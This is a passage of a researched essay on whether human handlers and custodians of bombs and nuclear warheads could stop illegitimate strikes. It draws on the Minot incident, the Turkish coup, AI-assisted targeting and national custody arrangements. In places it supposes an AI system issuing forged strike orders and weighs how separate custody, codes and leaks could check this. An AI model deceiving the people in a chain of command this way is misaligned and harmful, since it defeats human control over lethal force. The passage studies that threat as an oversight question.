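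According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), an official inquiry, the error began with the paperwork. Staff at Minot had planned to send two pylons, but decided to swap one for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They recorded the swap in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used for daily work, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed the warheads from the original pylon's missiles.

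At least eight further steps should have exposed the mistake. The list below also draws on the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), and on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), which uses testimony from the Air Force's investigation.

| What should have happened | What people did |
|---|---|
| The storage crew inspect every missile in the building before other work starts | Did not inspect them properly |
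| The towing crew wait for that inspection to finish | Began hooking up the trailer while it was under way |
| The towing crew check the payload of each missile | Did not check the second pylon |
| A deputy maintenance chief reports any mismatch in pylon numbers | Noticed the mismatch but did not report it or ask for a payload check |
| The munitions control centre looks up each pylon in a database | Did not look it up |
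| The aircraft's crew chief checks the payloads before accepting them | Did not check them |
| The bomber's radar navigator checks all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the pylon without warheads |
| The aircraft commander confirms the navigator's check and logs it | Did neither |

The general who led the Air Force investigation agreed at the hearing that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do.

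Many of these lapses had become habits. The first inspection should take about 45 minutes, and crews saved time by starting to tow before it ended. Staff had once used orange cones and placards on several sides to mark missiles that had no warheads, but by 2007 Minot used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover. The Defense Science Board found that some crew members did not think "verify" on a checklist meant a physical check. One airman at Minot simply asked a colleague whether the second pylon was "good to go", and the colleague said it was.

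At Barksdale the bomber stood for about nine hours with no special guard. At around 8.30 p.m. a munitions team came for the missiles. An airman shone a torch through a small window in one missile, as the procedure required, and saw a live warhead. Accounts differ on whether the pylon was still under the wing. The team called their superiors and kept the area secure until guards arrived. The warheads had left their store about 36 hours earlier, and nobody had noticed they were gone.

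If each of eight checks independently caught nine errors in ten, only one error in 100 million would get past them all. The checks at Minot were not independent, because everyone believed the missiles were harmless and each crew could assume that the one before had looked. The incident shows that adding people to a chain may add much less safety than this calculation would imply. One incident can't show how often such checks fail, since there is no count of the errors they catch.

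It also shows that one person who follows the procedure can be enough. But that airman found the error by reading a label on the warhead. Bombs aren't labeled with their targets, so handlers couldn't detect an illegitimate strike the same way. Even when there is a sign that something is wrong, a handler may not act on it, as when the deputy at Minot noticed one and did nothing.

The failed checks did not make a nuclear strike possible. The Air Force's investigation concluded that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles.

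### The attempted coup in Turkey

Unlike the Minot crews' mistake, the air attacks in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt were ordered. On 15 July, part of the country's armed forces tried to overthrow the government, and F-16s bombed the parliament and several police buildings in Ankara. The plotters ran the air attacks from Akıncı, an air base near the capital. The government blames followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whose movement denies involvement.

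*Sky terror* (Ünlü, 2017), an article in a pro-government newspaper, lists the strikes in the prosecutors' indictment by pilot and bomb type, usually with the time and aircraft number. The list includes about 13 bombs. Five were GBU-10s, laser-guided bombs of the 2,000-pound class, and one of these killed 44 people at a police special operations base. The rest were 500-pound Mark 82s. Ünlü does not name the people who loaded the bombs, and there seems to be no reliable public account of when they loaded them or what their superiors told them.

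Pilots in the coup attempt at Akinci air base may have switched to jets that stood ready instead of waiting for a crew to reload the first one. Captain Uğur Uzunoğlu dropped a bomb from one F-16 at around midnight and another from a different F-16 at 2.35 a.m. Hüseyin Türk, who was with him on the first flight, was bombing from a third aircraft by 3.14 a.m. None of the aircraft identified by number is listed as flying two separate sorties. At least one F-16 was carrying ammunition when it took off without permission at 10.08 p.m., according to Alaturka's *Part II of indictment in Akinci jet base coup bid case*. Anyone who had loaded it earlier that day could have thought the job was routine.

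Even if crews did all the loading that night, the plotters needed few of them. About six aircraft dropped the bombs. American crews take 50 minutes to load an F-16, and at that rate two three-person crews could have armed all six aircraft in two and a half hours.

Those crews could not have learned all the targets in advance, because the pilots received some of them by radio. Hürriyet Daily News' *July 15 and the Akıncı base (15)* quotes recordings in the indictment. At about 10.15 p.m. the base told the pilots of four F-16s that had just taken off, "If you detect a move, shoot." At 12.42 a.m. it ordered another pilot to destroy the police headquarters. Uzunoğlu said that an unidentified person on the radio had told him to bomb the special operations base. He had good reason to plead ignorance, but if his account is true, the people who armed his aircraft could hardly have known more than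 he did.

The F-16s also refueled in the air. The War Zone's *The Harrowing Tale of Erdogan's Aerial Escape to Istanbul* describes two tanker aircraft from Incirlik, a base in southern Turkey, while Arabian Aerospace puts the number at up to four. Refueling in the air let the jets fly longer without landing for ground crews to refuel them, but it made the plotters depend on the tanker crews. It is also unclear what those crews believed they were supporting.

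What commanders told soldiers on the ground is much better documented. The European Court of Human Rights' *Mahmut Onur Uçar against Türkiye* (2024) summarises a Turkish court's findings about a tank battalion in Ankara. From the end of May, the battalion repaired its tanks and serviced their guns, giving the impression that it was preparing for drills or for the Syrian border. The tanks were refuelled the day before the coup. On the night of the coup, officers who knew of the plot took the tanks out of storage, equipped them with ammunition and told the soldiers that terrorists had attacked the parliament and the General Staff building.

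Defendants elsewhere gave similar accounts. DW's *Largest post-coup trial opens in Turkey* reports that the first defendant to testify in a mass trial in 2017, a cadet, said his commander had told troops to prepare because of a terror attack. The mechanics who repaired the tanks in May had an even more ordinary explanation for their work, like the drivers who unknowingly carried Ukraine's drones into Russia.

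The Turkish court did not accept that the tank crews had been deceived. It sentenced Uçar, a lieutenant who commanded one of the tanks, to life in prison, and held that nobody has to obey an order to commit a crime, even in the armed forces. The prime minister had announced on television at 11 p.m. that a coup was under way, and the tanks left barracks 45 minutes later. The soldiers had their phones with them. Civilians repeatedly stopped the tanks on the way and told the crews there had been no terrorist attack.

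All of these clues came from outside the chain of command. A loader in a munitions area, where safety rules often keep phones out, would have had fewer, and one who finished work before the coup began would have had none.

The court record is disputed. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, which is critical of the Turkish government, reports that officers testifying in 2025 and 2026 have challenged the official account and allege that Hulusi Akar, then head of the armed forces, kept his authority that night. If officers still disagree ten years later about who was in command, a load crew could hardly have settled the question before the aircraft took off.

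### Who obstructed the coup?

At least one ammunition depot supplied the plotters' troops. CNN Türk's *Darbeci askerlere "20 bin mermi" dağıtılmış* reports that the depot at Yalova airfield issued 20,000 rounds to soldiers bound for Istanbul. A captain there told investigators that staff handed out the first 7,000 on orders, and that a second order then required everyone to return their weapons and ammunition. The rounds were for small arms, not aircraft bombs, but custodians had the same role in releasing them.

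Yüksel Binici, a retired non-commissioned officer, said that fellow support staff at Akıncı had sabotaged the roughly 60 F-16s there by removing parts of their targeting systems. His account appears in *July 15 Coup Attempt Yüksel Binici*, published by the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, and nobody seems to have confirmed it. F-16s from the base were still dropping bombs after 6 a.m., so the sabotage can't have reached every aircraft. Some technicians may have disabled some jets, but the evidence is too weak to establish that handlers stopped an attack.

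Civilians did obstruct flights. Arabian Aerospace reports that vehicles blocked the runway at Kayseri, in central Turkey, to stop transport aircraft after an airlift of ammunition for the rebels had begun. People living near Akıncı set fire to hay bales to obscure the pilots' view with smoke. They knew from the news what the aircraft were for, though they had no access to work orders or bombs.

### Two thousand munitions in 96 hours

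Turkish loaders had perhaps a dozen bombs to question. In the 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, AI helped American forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the Iran figures in a sworn declaration. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports that Task & Purpose confirmed the document was authentic.

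That is 500 targets a day, or about one every three minutes, which is about 50% faster than the average for the first 39 days of the war. Stanley does not say in that sentence how much of the work AI did. Former commanders told Schogol that AI was mainly used to speed up the analysis of where and when to strike. One of them, General Joseph Votel, said that in his time there had been too few analysts to review all the information the military collected.

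No individual load crew worked at that pace. Suppose aircraft delivered 1,500 of the munitions, two per sortie, and each crew loaded four sorties a day, as in the earlier example of an F-35 squadron. The work would then need

1,500 ÷ (2 × 4 × 4) = 47 crews

over the four days, and each crew would load eight bombs a day. They would have time to check the type, the fuze and the serial number of each one. They could not check the eight targets, however long they had, without the coordinates, the intelligence behind them and the training to judge it.

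The pace matters more to the people who do review targets. If each review took one person an hour, 21 people would have to be reviewing targets at all times. Twenty illegitimate strikes would add only 1 per cent to the total, and a crew that loaded eight bombs a day would have no chance of noticing the increase.

### Delay, witnesses and leaks

Handlers can hinder an order without understanding it. One team would need 10 to 20 hours to build the 120 bombs in the false order described earlier, and in that time somebody at headquarters might ask why the base was building them. The work also creates witnesses, whom a human plotter has to deceive or recruit, and each one might talk.

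Suppose each handler has a 1 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. With 150 handlers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 78 per cent.

With the fifty handlers that the published figure gives for Britain's carriers after automation, the chance of a warning falls to 39 per cent. A ship could therefore keep its full rate of strikes while losing half the chance of a warning it had before automation. The real chances before and after automation are probably lower, because the calculation treats the handlers as independent. The people at Minot shared one false belief, and the tank crews in Ankara had all heard the same story about terrorists.

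The Minot incident supports the argument about leaks. According to PeaceVoice's opinion piece *Armed B-52 Overflight* (2007), the Air Force at first issued a notice saying it expected no press interest, and a few officers then gave the story to the Military Times. PeaceVoice credits the leak with forcing an investigation, although Air Force generals told the Senate that one had begun immediately. Publicity probably added to the pressure for punishment and reform. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts, and the defence secretary later cited the incident when he asked the service's two most senior leaders to resign.

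But the leak came after the flight, and a leak about a real strike could also come too late to stop it. Fear of exposure might still deter a general who could go to prison, but it is much less clear that it would deter an AI system issuing false orders. Delay is useful only if someone outside the loading crew is checking for false orders and has the authority to stop the work. In Ankara, the prime minister told the country at 11 p.m. what was happening, but pilots were still taking off in armed aircraft hours later.

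## How does separate custody of nuclear warheads work?

A load crew at Akıncı would have had nobody outside the base to tell them whether an order was genuine. For nuclear weapons, some governments have deliberately added that outside check by having a separate organisation keep the warheads. Its custodians hand one over to the unit that would fire it only if they accept the order to do so. They can decide whether the order is valid by checking a code or a signature, without knowing the target.

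### Civilian custody in the United States

The United States began with a strict form of separate custody. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians, though the president could order it to deliver some to the armed forces. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top secret internal account, President Truman learned in April 1947 that the country had about 13 weapons. Nobody had assembled any of them, and no competent team was available to do it.

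The armed forces soon asked for the weapons. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran their joint atomic weapons organisation, argued in May 1948 that the bombs had to be ready in an emergency under a single military command. He also thought that the men who would use them must already have handled, assembled and repaired them. He drafted a memorandum warning that if two authorities controlled one function, confusion might keep somebody from acting.

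Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. He also expected skilled civilians to find improvements while inspecting them. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, had less technical reasons. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) finds from Lilienthal's journals that Lilienthal believed the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and that he wanted to defend the AEC's independence.

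Truman sided with the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1948, calling custody "the proper function of the civil authorities". The Soviet Union was blockading Berlin at the time, and he had just ordered B-29 bombers to Europe, but their bombs stayed in America.

Civilian custody gave the AEC little physical control over the bombs. By 1950 one storage site, code-named Baker, had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military staff, including some 200 guards. The military staff inspected and maintained the bombs under the civilians' supervision. The civilians could not have stopped them from taking a bomb by force, and at least one member of the AEC came to think its custody was "an empty concept". But the arrangement did keep complete weapons away from the bomber bases, so a commander in England who wanted to start a nuclear war in 1948 had no usable bomb.

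Over the next two decades, presidents handed over the stock in stages.

| Date of the president's decision | What the armed forces received |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Bombs without nuclear cores, for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier |
| April 1951 | A small number of cores, which went to Guam in June |
| June 1953 | Enough cores to match the bombs at sea and at bases where the United States could decide alone |
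| February 1959 | Every weapon already stationed with the forces, including the most powerful |
| February 1967 | All remaining finished weapons |

Wellerstein stresses that no single decision ended civilian control. In 1953 the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held all but a few dozen. By 1961 the stockpile had grown to about 18,000, and the military held 90 per cent. The AEC's share, about 1,800 weapons, still exceeded the entire 1953 stockpile.

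The AEC itself eventually proposed giving up custody of the rest because it had decided that its custody served no practical purpose. The change eliminated 36 jobs and saved $293,000 a year. Civilians still hold American warheads before they enter military service and after they are retired. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency builds the warheads and delivers them to the military, and the military returns retired warheads to the department for dismantling, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Dismantling the Bomb and Managing the Nuclear Materials* describes.

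### When the core was a separate part

The early transfers could be partial because the nuclear core, or capsule, was a separate part, and the rest of the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. A president could therefore station the bulky part overseas, keep the core at home and have a fast aircraft deliver the core in a crisis. This shortened the preparations for a strike without giving the bomber base a usable weapon.

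In August 1955 President Eisenhower decided to send weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, to military bases and ships. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept custody of them and sent civilians to look after them. Nobody could put a nuclear capsule into one of these weapons unless an AEC custodian approved and was present.

The military objected within months. Crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the weapon, so if a bomber already carried a weapon without one, they had to unload it first. A bomber that fled a threatened base with an incomplete weapon would have to land before it could attack. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, also warned that a civilian living aboard a warship might give away what the ship was carrying.

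The AEC gave way, and from June 1956 military officers could act as its custodians on ships and during transport. From February 1957 they did so wherever the forces kept these weapons. A ship's captain or base commander held the weapons on the AEC's behalf. The same officer was responsible for both withholding a weapon and using it, so custody was only formally separate.

Newer designs had the core sealed inside, so there was no separate capsule for the custodian to hold. Missiles made separate custody even less practical, because a missile in a silo or submarine needed its warhead already fitted to be usable at short notice. According to the Department of Defense history, separate custody of such warheads would have seriously weakened the American deterrent, since the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes.

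Wellerstein warns against blaming the designs too much, arguing that engineers could have designed weapons to suit civilian custody if it had been the main concern. The 1960 rules for American weapons in Europe support him, because they used a different removable part, the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate. For slower ground-based systems with sealed cores, an American custodian kept the plug until an authenticated order arrived.

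The United States used the same method on its own territory. As late as 1969, state National Guards operated more than half of the active air-defence units on the American mainland. Guardsmen were not Defense Department employees and could not legally have custody of nuclear warheads, so a separate detachment at each site controlled access to the plug. The guardsmen had the missile, the radar and the launcher, but could not use the warhead without someone from another organisation.

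### Russia's 12th Main Directorate

In Russia, the separate custodian is a military body, the 12th Main Directorate of the defence ministry. It collects nuclear weapons from the assembly plant, stores and services them, and delivers them to combat units. According to *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, the directorate gives up custody only when a weapon is on a delivery system that is going on combat duty. In practice, this applies only to weapons on long-range missiles, on land and in submarines.

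This account draws partly on a semi-official history of the directorate, and several details are likely rather than certain. When the Rocket Forces deploy a new land-based missile, the directorate's unit at the base collects the warheads from one of twelve national stores. The missile goes into its silo or onto its mobile launcher without them. A directorate crew then fits the warheads and hands over the complete missile. If the missile later comes off duty for maintenance, its warheads probably go back to the directorate's store at the base.

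Russian bombers do not patrol with nuclear weapons, so the directorate keeps their warheads. The store may be several kilometres from the runway, and its crews would have to bring the warheads over and fit them to cruise missiles before anyone could load the aircraft.

Warheads for shorter-range weapons normally stay in the national stores. In what Russian planners call a "threatening period", the directorate would move them to smaller stores near the combat units. In a severe crisis, its mobile teams could drive them directly to the units and arm the weapons in the field. Some of the smaller stores are several hundred kilometres from the national store that supplies them. Assuming an average speed of 50 km/h, a convoy would take six hours to travel 300 km, not counting the work at either end.

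Russia has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. Until 2009, most of the nuclear storage units at combat bases belonged to the air force, the Rocket Forces or another service. Since then, the directorate has controlled all of them.

This differs from the barrier Truman defended because the custodians and the combat units answer to the same ministry. Separating them does little to restrain that ministry, but it does restrain a single missile brigade. A rebellious commander with launchers and trained crews would still have no nuclear warheads, and would have to deceive the directorate or attack one of its stores to get them.

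### Vaults beneath the aircraft

American nuclear bombs in Europe are in separate custody even though they are stored inside the aircraft shelters, in underground vaults that can each hold up to four bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *The C-17A Has Been Cleared To Transport B61-12 Nuclear Bomb To Europe* (2023) put the total at about 100 bombs at six bases in five countries.

At one base each in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, an American squadron of about 110 people stores and maintains nuclear bombs for the host country's pilots. Podvig and Serrat explain that only an order from the American national command authority would release the bombs to the host country's wing commander. A bomb may be in a vault directly beneath the aircraft that would carry it, but the aircraft's pilots are not authorized to open the vault.

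By contrast, Aviano, the other Italian base, has little separation between custodian and user, because an American fighter wing has custody of the bombs there. Incirlik in Turkey had bombs but no American fighter wing when Podvig and Serrat wrote, so American aircraft would have had to make a long flight to collect them.

The vaults were deliberately placed beneath the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force has argued that spreading the bombs among the shelters makes them safer, more likely to survive an attack and more readily available. Russia's twelve national stores, by comparison, present an enemy with few targets.

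Only one American unit, the 62nd Airlift Wing near Seattle, may fly the Air Force's nuclear warheads. Anyone using a forged order to bring more bombs to Europe would have to deceive that wing as well as the custodians at both ends.

In 1960 American politicians and defense officials disagreed about when the United States lost custody of nuclear weapons attached to allied fighters on alert. Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the congressional committee considering the issue, accepted that an American soldier beside a parked aircraft was almost as good as one guarding a bunker, but not "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody once the weapon was on the aircraft. The Defense Department disagreed with both. It held that the United States kept custody as long as anyone would need "an act of force" to get the weapon without permission.

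### Two people, screening and coded locks

Custody also depends on who can touch a weapon. Under the American two-person rule, at least two certified people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, calls this rule the most important part of procedural security.

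The rule mainly protects against one disloyal or careless person. It protects less well when both people share a false belief, as the Minot–Barksdale incident showed on a larger scale.

Before joining the programme, each candidate goes through a security investigation and a medical evaluation. Officials also review the candidate's personnel file and professional qualifications, and hold an interview in which the candidate can disclose anything that might be relevant. Supervisors keep evaluating people on the job and remove those who no longer meet the standard. The handbook lists loyalty, integrity, trustworthiness, behaviour and competence among the qualities to look for. Such people should be less likely to steal a weapon or misuse it alone, but they may be no more likely to question an order that looks valid, because the programme also selects people who can be relied on to do their job.

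Permissive action links, which are coded locks, still protect a weapon if physical custody fails. In June 1965 the Johnson administration ordered that nuclear weapons for NATO commands in continental Europe be fitted with these locks as soon as possible, starting with those on quick alert. The order covered weapons for both American and allied forces.

A lock gives control of the weapon largely to whoever has the code. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, the political scientist Feaver (2017) therefore treats the lock as only one layer of control. He calls the devices hardware and the rules about who holds and distributes the codes software, meaning procedures rather than computer programs. He calls people the "wetware" and thinks they matter most.

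American warheads also contain safety switches, but their main purpose is to stop lightning or a fire from setting off the weapon. One of them opens only when it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses that signals human intent. According to the Department of Defense handbook, a person has to enter that pattern, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The switch would still open if the person entering the pattern were acting on a forged order.

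### Forging two orders instead of one

If someone sent a false order to a Russian short-range missile unit whose nuclear warheads were in a distant store, the unit could fire a conventional missile at most. To cause a nuclear strike, the forger would also have to persuade the 12th Main Directorate to release and deliver the warheads, and keep up the deception for the hours this took.

But custodians must also hand over weapons when a valid order arrives, so a convincing enough forged order would get them to release the weapons. The "act of force" test from 1960 does not help here, because a deceived custodian hands over the weapon willingly.

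How much the second order adds depends on whether the custodians check it independently. Suppose a missile crew would believe one forged order in ten, and so would the custodians. If their checks have nothing in common, both groups would believe the forger in

1/10 × 1/10 = 1 case in 100.

If both units receive their orders over the same network and check them against the same codes, a forgery that deceives one will probably deceive the other. The chance of deceiving both then stays close to one in ten, and separate custody adds little besides delay.

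The civilian custodians of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) depended largely on the military's communications. Under a procedure that Eisenhower approved in April 1956, certain military commanders could declare a defence emergency without asking him. The custodians would learn of it through normal military channels and would then transfer all finished weapons in AEC custody to the military. A false message on that one network might therefore have been enough to make them release their stock, even though they belonged to a separate organisation.

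A revised agreement in 1960 made transfers harder. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority could now order one, and the military commander at each site had to give the custodian a signed certificate containing a code word. The custodians received the word from the AEC, while the Joint Chiefs received it from the Defense Department, so a custodian could check the word on the certificate against a copy that had come by another route.

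Once the word matched, the custodian had to release the weapons immediately. The agreement let civilians check whether an order was authentic but gave them no say in whether it was wise, so they would have had to obey a genuine but disastrous order from the Joint Chiefs.

### Always and never

Governments could make custody much stricter by adding custodians, codes and distance. They hold back because they also want the weapons to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, calls this the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available for authorised use, but must never be used by accident or without authorisation. The Pentagon's handbook states official policy in almost the same words.

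The two aims often conflict. Keeping a capsule in a civilian's safe protects against a rogue bomber crew, but it may also put the capsule out of reach when the president wants a strike. In June 1955 a practice alert exposed potentially serious delays in transferring weapons from the AEC, which led to the automatic transfer procedure. Automatic transfer made bombs more likely to be available in a real war, but also easier to obtain through a false alarm.

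Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third aim, an unusually high degree of civilian control. This aim is hardest to reconcile with the other two when an enemy might kill the president or cut communications before anyone can issue an order. Presidents from Eisenhower to Ford dealt with this through pre-delegation, which authorised up to seven senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances without a further decision from the president.

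Pre-delegation undermines both coded locks and independent custodians, because a commander who must be able to act without hearing from Washington cannot depend on a code or release order that only Washington can send. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to all subordinates. The system then relies on the commander's integrity. The United States reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these powers in 1976, and whether any remain is not public.

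Stricter rules can also fail through what Feaver describes as a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions give subordinates a reason to find ways around them, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. For example, a custodian whose checks repeatedly delay exercises may come under pressure to shorten the checks, which would weaken the barrier without changing the written rules.

States have settled the dilemma differently over time. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they move between "delegative and assertive" arrangements as their fear of a surprise attack and their relations with their own officers change. Separate custody that prevents a launch in peacetime may therefore be weakest in a crisis, when leaders have moved warheads closer to their launchers and given commanders more freedom to use them.

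Feaver does not think people should be removed from the launch system. He told the senators that building one without people had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had considered this extremely foolhardy. He wanted reforms that gave people more time to think without leaving the weapons unusable in a crisis.

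## Which states still keep warheads apart from their launchers?

A custodian can withhold a warhead only while it is off its missile or aircraft. At the start of 2026, most of the world's usable warheads were still kept off their launchers. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles. Of these, 4,012 were deployed, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles on high alert. The other 5,733 were in central storage.

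Kristensen and Korda count a warhead as "deployed" if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces, so a deployed warhead is not always mated to its launcher. A bomb in a bunker at a bomber base counts, even though somebody still has to fetch and load it. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons until February 2026, counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

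| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Deployed but stored at air bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 200 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 |
| China | 620 | 34 | – |
| France | 290 | 280 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | – |
| India | 190 | 12 | – |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | – |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | – |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | – |

The last column adds up to 640. Subtracting it leaves at most

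4,012 − 640 = 3,372

warheads on missiles. The other 6,373, about two-thirds of the stockpile, still need handlers. The true number on missiles is probably lower, because Britain's 120 deployed warheads include about 80 assigned to submarines that are not at sea.

### Missiles with no handling left

Missiles on alert already have their warheads fitted, so handlers have no work left to do before launch. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russian missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes. Knox (2026) explains in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the American campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the United States can also launch its silo missiles on warning of an attack, and that nobody can recall them afterwards. In the formula L + rt, L is therefore at least 2,100 for nuclear warheads, and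 a custodian who doubts an order cannot stop these launches by withholding the warheads.

Where warheads stay on their launchers, other controls have to prevent a wrongful launch. They include limits on who may give the order, codes that authenticate it and launch crews who must carry it out. In Russia, only three people are thought to have the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and an order from President Putin also needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. These controls apply to the order, not the weapon, so they depend on the command network, where AI is thought to do mainly supporting jobs such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

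### China

For decades China stored its warheads, missiles and launchers separately, and had procedures for bringing them together in a crisis. Most of its warheads are still in central and regional stores. Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 may now be on missiles, compared with 24 a year earlier, but say there is "considerable uncertainty" about the figure.

The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces describe drills called "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", in which missile units keep some launchers ready to fire. According to the Pentagon, a few mobile battalions may have warheads on their missiles during peacetime exercises. American officials also told Kristensen and Korda privately that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry nuclear-armed missiles.

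China has six missile submarines that can each carry 12 missiles. At one warhead per missile, one armed submarine would account for 12 of the 34 warheads, leaving 22 on land. The chapter does not give a breakdown.

Outsiders cannot check any of this. Writing about Russia, Kristensen and colleagues warn that the American military tends to favour worst-case estimates, and the same caution seems sensible for China. The claim about submarines is still fairly plausible, because a submarine on patrol cannot easily return for its warheads when a war starts.

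Silos also create pressure to keep warheads on missiles, because they are fixed and an enemy can target them in advance. According to the Pentagon, China is preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. Its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. A missile from the United States takes roughly half an hour to reach China. Crews could not bring a warhead from storage and fit it in the remaining time, so launching on warning requires warheads to be on the missiles already.

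The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for the yearbook, puts the number in the hundreds. No public evidence shows that any of these missiles has a nuclear warhead. A silo without a warhead can still be useful, because an attacker who doesn't know which silos are armed may have to aim at them all.

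Kristensen and Korda assign 150 warheads to the missile type designed for those silos. If China mounted all 150 on missiles, its deployed total could rise from 34 to as many as 184. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and repeated this in a November 2025 white paper. Firing on warning could arguably be consistent with that promise, but storing warheads separately from missiles made the promise easier to believe.

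### India

India has also long been thought to store its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda now estimate, again with considerable uncertainty, that it may occasionally deploy about 12 warheads on one submarine. A year earlier, they estimated that it deployed none.

The evidence that India no longer keeps all its warheads apart from their launchers is weaker than the evidence for China. Kristensen and Korda infer the change from India's submarine patrols and its move towards keeping missiles in canisters. Crews can store and move a missile in a canister ready to fire, but if the warhead is elsewhere, they have to open the canister and fit the warhead first, which loses much of the time the canister was meant to save. However, a missile in a canister may still have no warhead, and a submarine can patrol without nuclear weapons to train its crew.

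The figure of 12 matches a full load for INS Arihant, India's first missile submarine, whose four tubes can hold 12 short-range missiles. These missiles reach only about 700 km, so the submarine would have to sail fairly close to its target. A larger replacement with a range of 3,500 km still needs testing. India reportedly commissioned a third submarine in April 2026, with eight tubes for the larger missile, and expects a fourth in 2027. More submarines and longer-range missiles would make armed patrols more useful.

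### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Pakistan stores its warheads separately from their launchers, according to Kristensen and Korda. They say this in a single sentence and do not describe the storage sites, who has custody of the warheads, or how long it would take to put them on launchers.

Some of Pakistan's missiles would be awkward to keep apart from their warheads in a war. The Nasr, for which Kristensen and Korda count 24 launchers, has a range of only 70 km, so handlers would have to bring the warheads to launchers near the front or fit them before the launchers moved forward. Pakistan is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which may be ready in 2027 and would create the same pressure to keep warheads fitted as India's patrols do.

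Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and it is only assumed to store its warheads apart from their launchers. That assumption is probably least secure for the ten of its estimated 90 warheads that are for missiles its submarines could launch.

North Korea has probably assembled about 60 warheads. Kristensen and Korda list none as deployed, and no public evidence shows that it has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles.

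### Russia's short-range weapons

Russia has about 1,794 warheads for non-strategic weapons, meaning shorter-range missiles, aircraft bombs, torpedoes and air-defence missiles. The Russian government and Western intelligence sources say these warheads normally stay in storage.

Russian forces practise taking nuclear weapons out of storage. Podvig and Serrat cite an exercise in February 2013 that reportedly moved nuclear weapons from national storage sites to smaller ones near combat units. In May 2024 Russia began a more public series of drills. According to its defence ministry, missile crews practised collecting nuclear munitions, fitting them to Iskander short-range missiles and driving to launch positions, while air crews practised arming aircraft with them. Belarusian forces joined a second stage in June, and a third began at the end of July. The ministry described munitions used in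 the later stages as training versions.

Such drills probably make a real delivery faster and may also make it look more routine. A Russian crew used to delivering training warheads might fail to notice live ones, as the crews at Minot did, though live ones should come with different paperwork and guards.

Putin said in December 2024 that it was important to keep non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert". Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he meant the launchers or their warheads. They have seen no sign that Russia normally mates warheads with these launchers, and say that doing so would be a significant change.

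### Belarus

Russia may have moved some of these warheads to Belarus, where they would be closer to NATO. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed in December 2024 that his country had dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. The most likely site is a military depot near Asipovichy, in the centre of the country. By the end of 2025 builders had added a rail transfer point, several layers of fencing, radiation monitors and air-defence positions.

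Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence that warheads or their custodians were in Belarus in January 2026. In May, Kristensen and colleagues wrote that a nuclear storage site in Belarus appeared to be nearly complete, but that does not show whether it holds any weapons.

The launchers are easier to find than the warheads. Iskander missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft are already in Belarus, and in December 2025 Russia released a video of its new Oreshnik missile operating there. All of these can also carry conventional weapons. Handlers would have to bring warheads from Russia before any of the launchers could make a nuclear attack, unless the depot already holds some, in which case they might have to drive them only a short distance.

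### How long would it take to load stored warheads?

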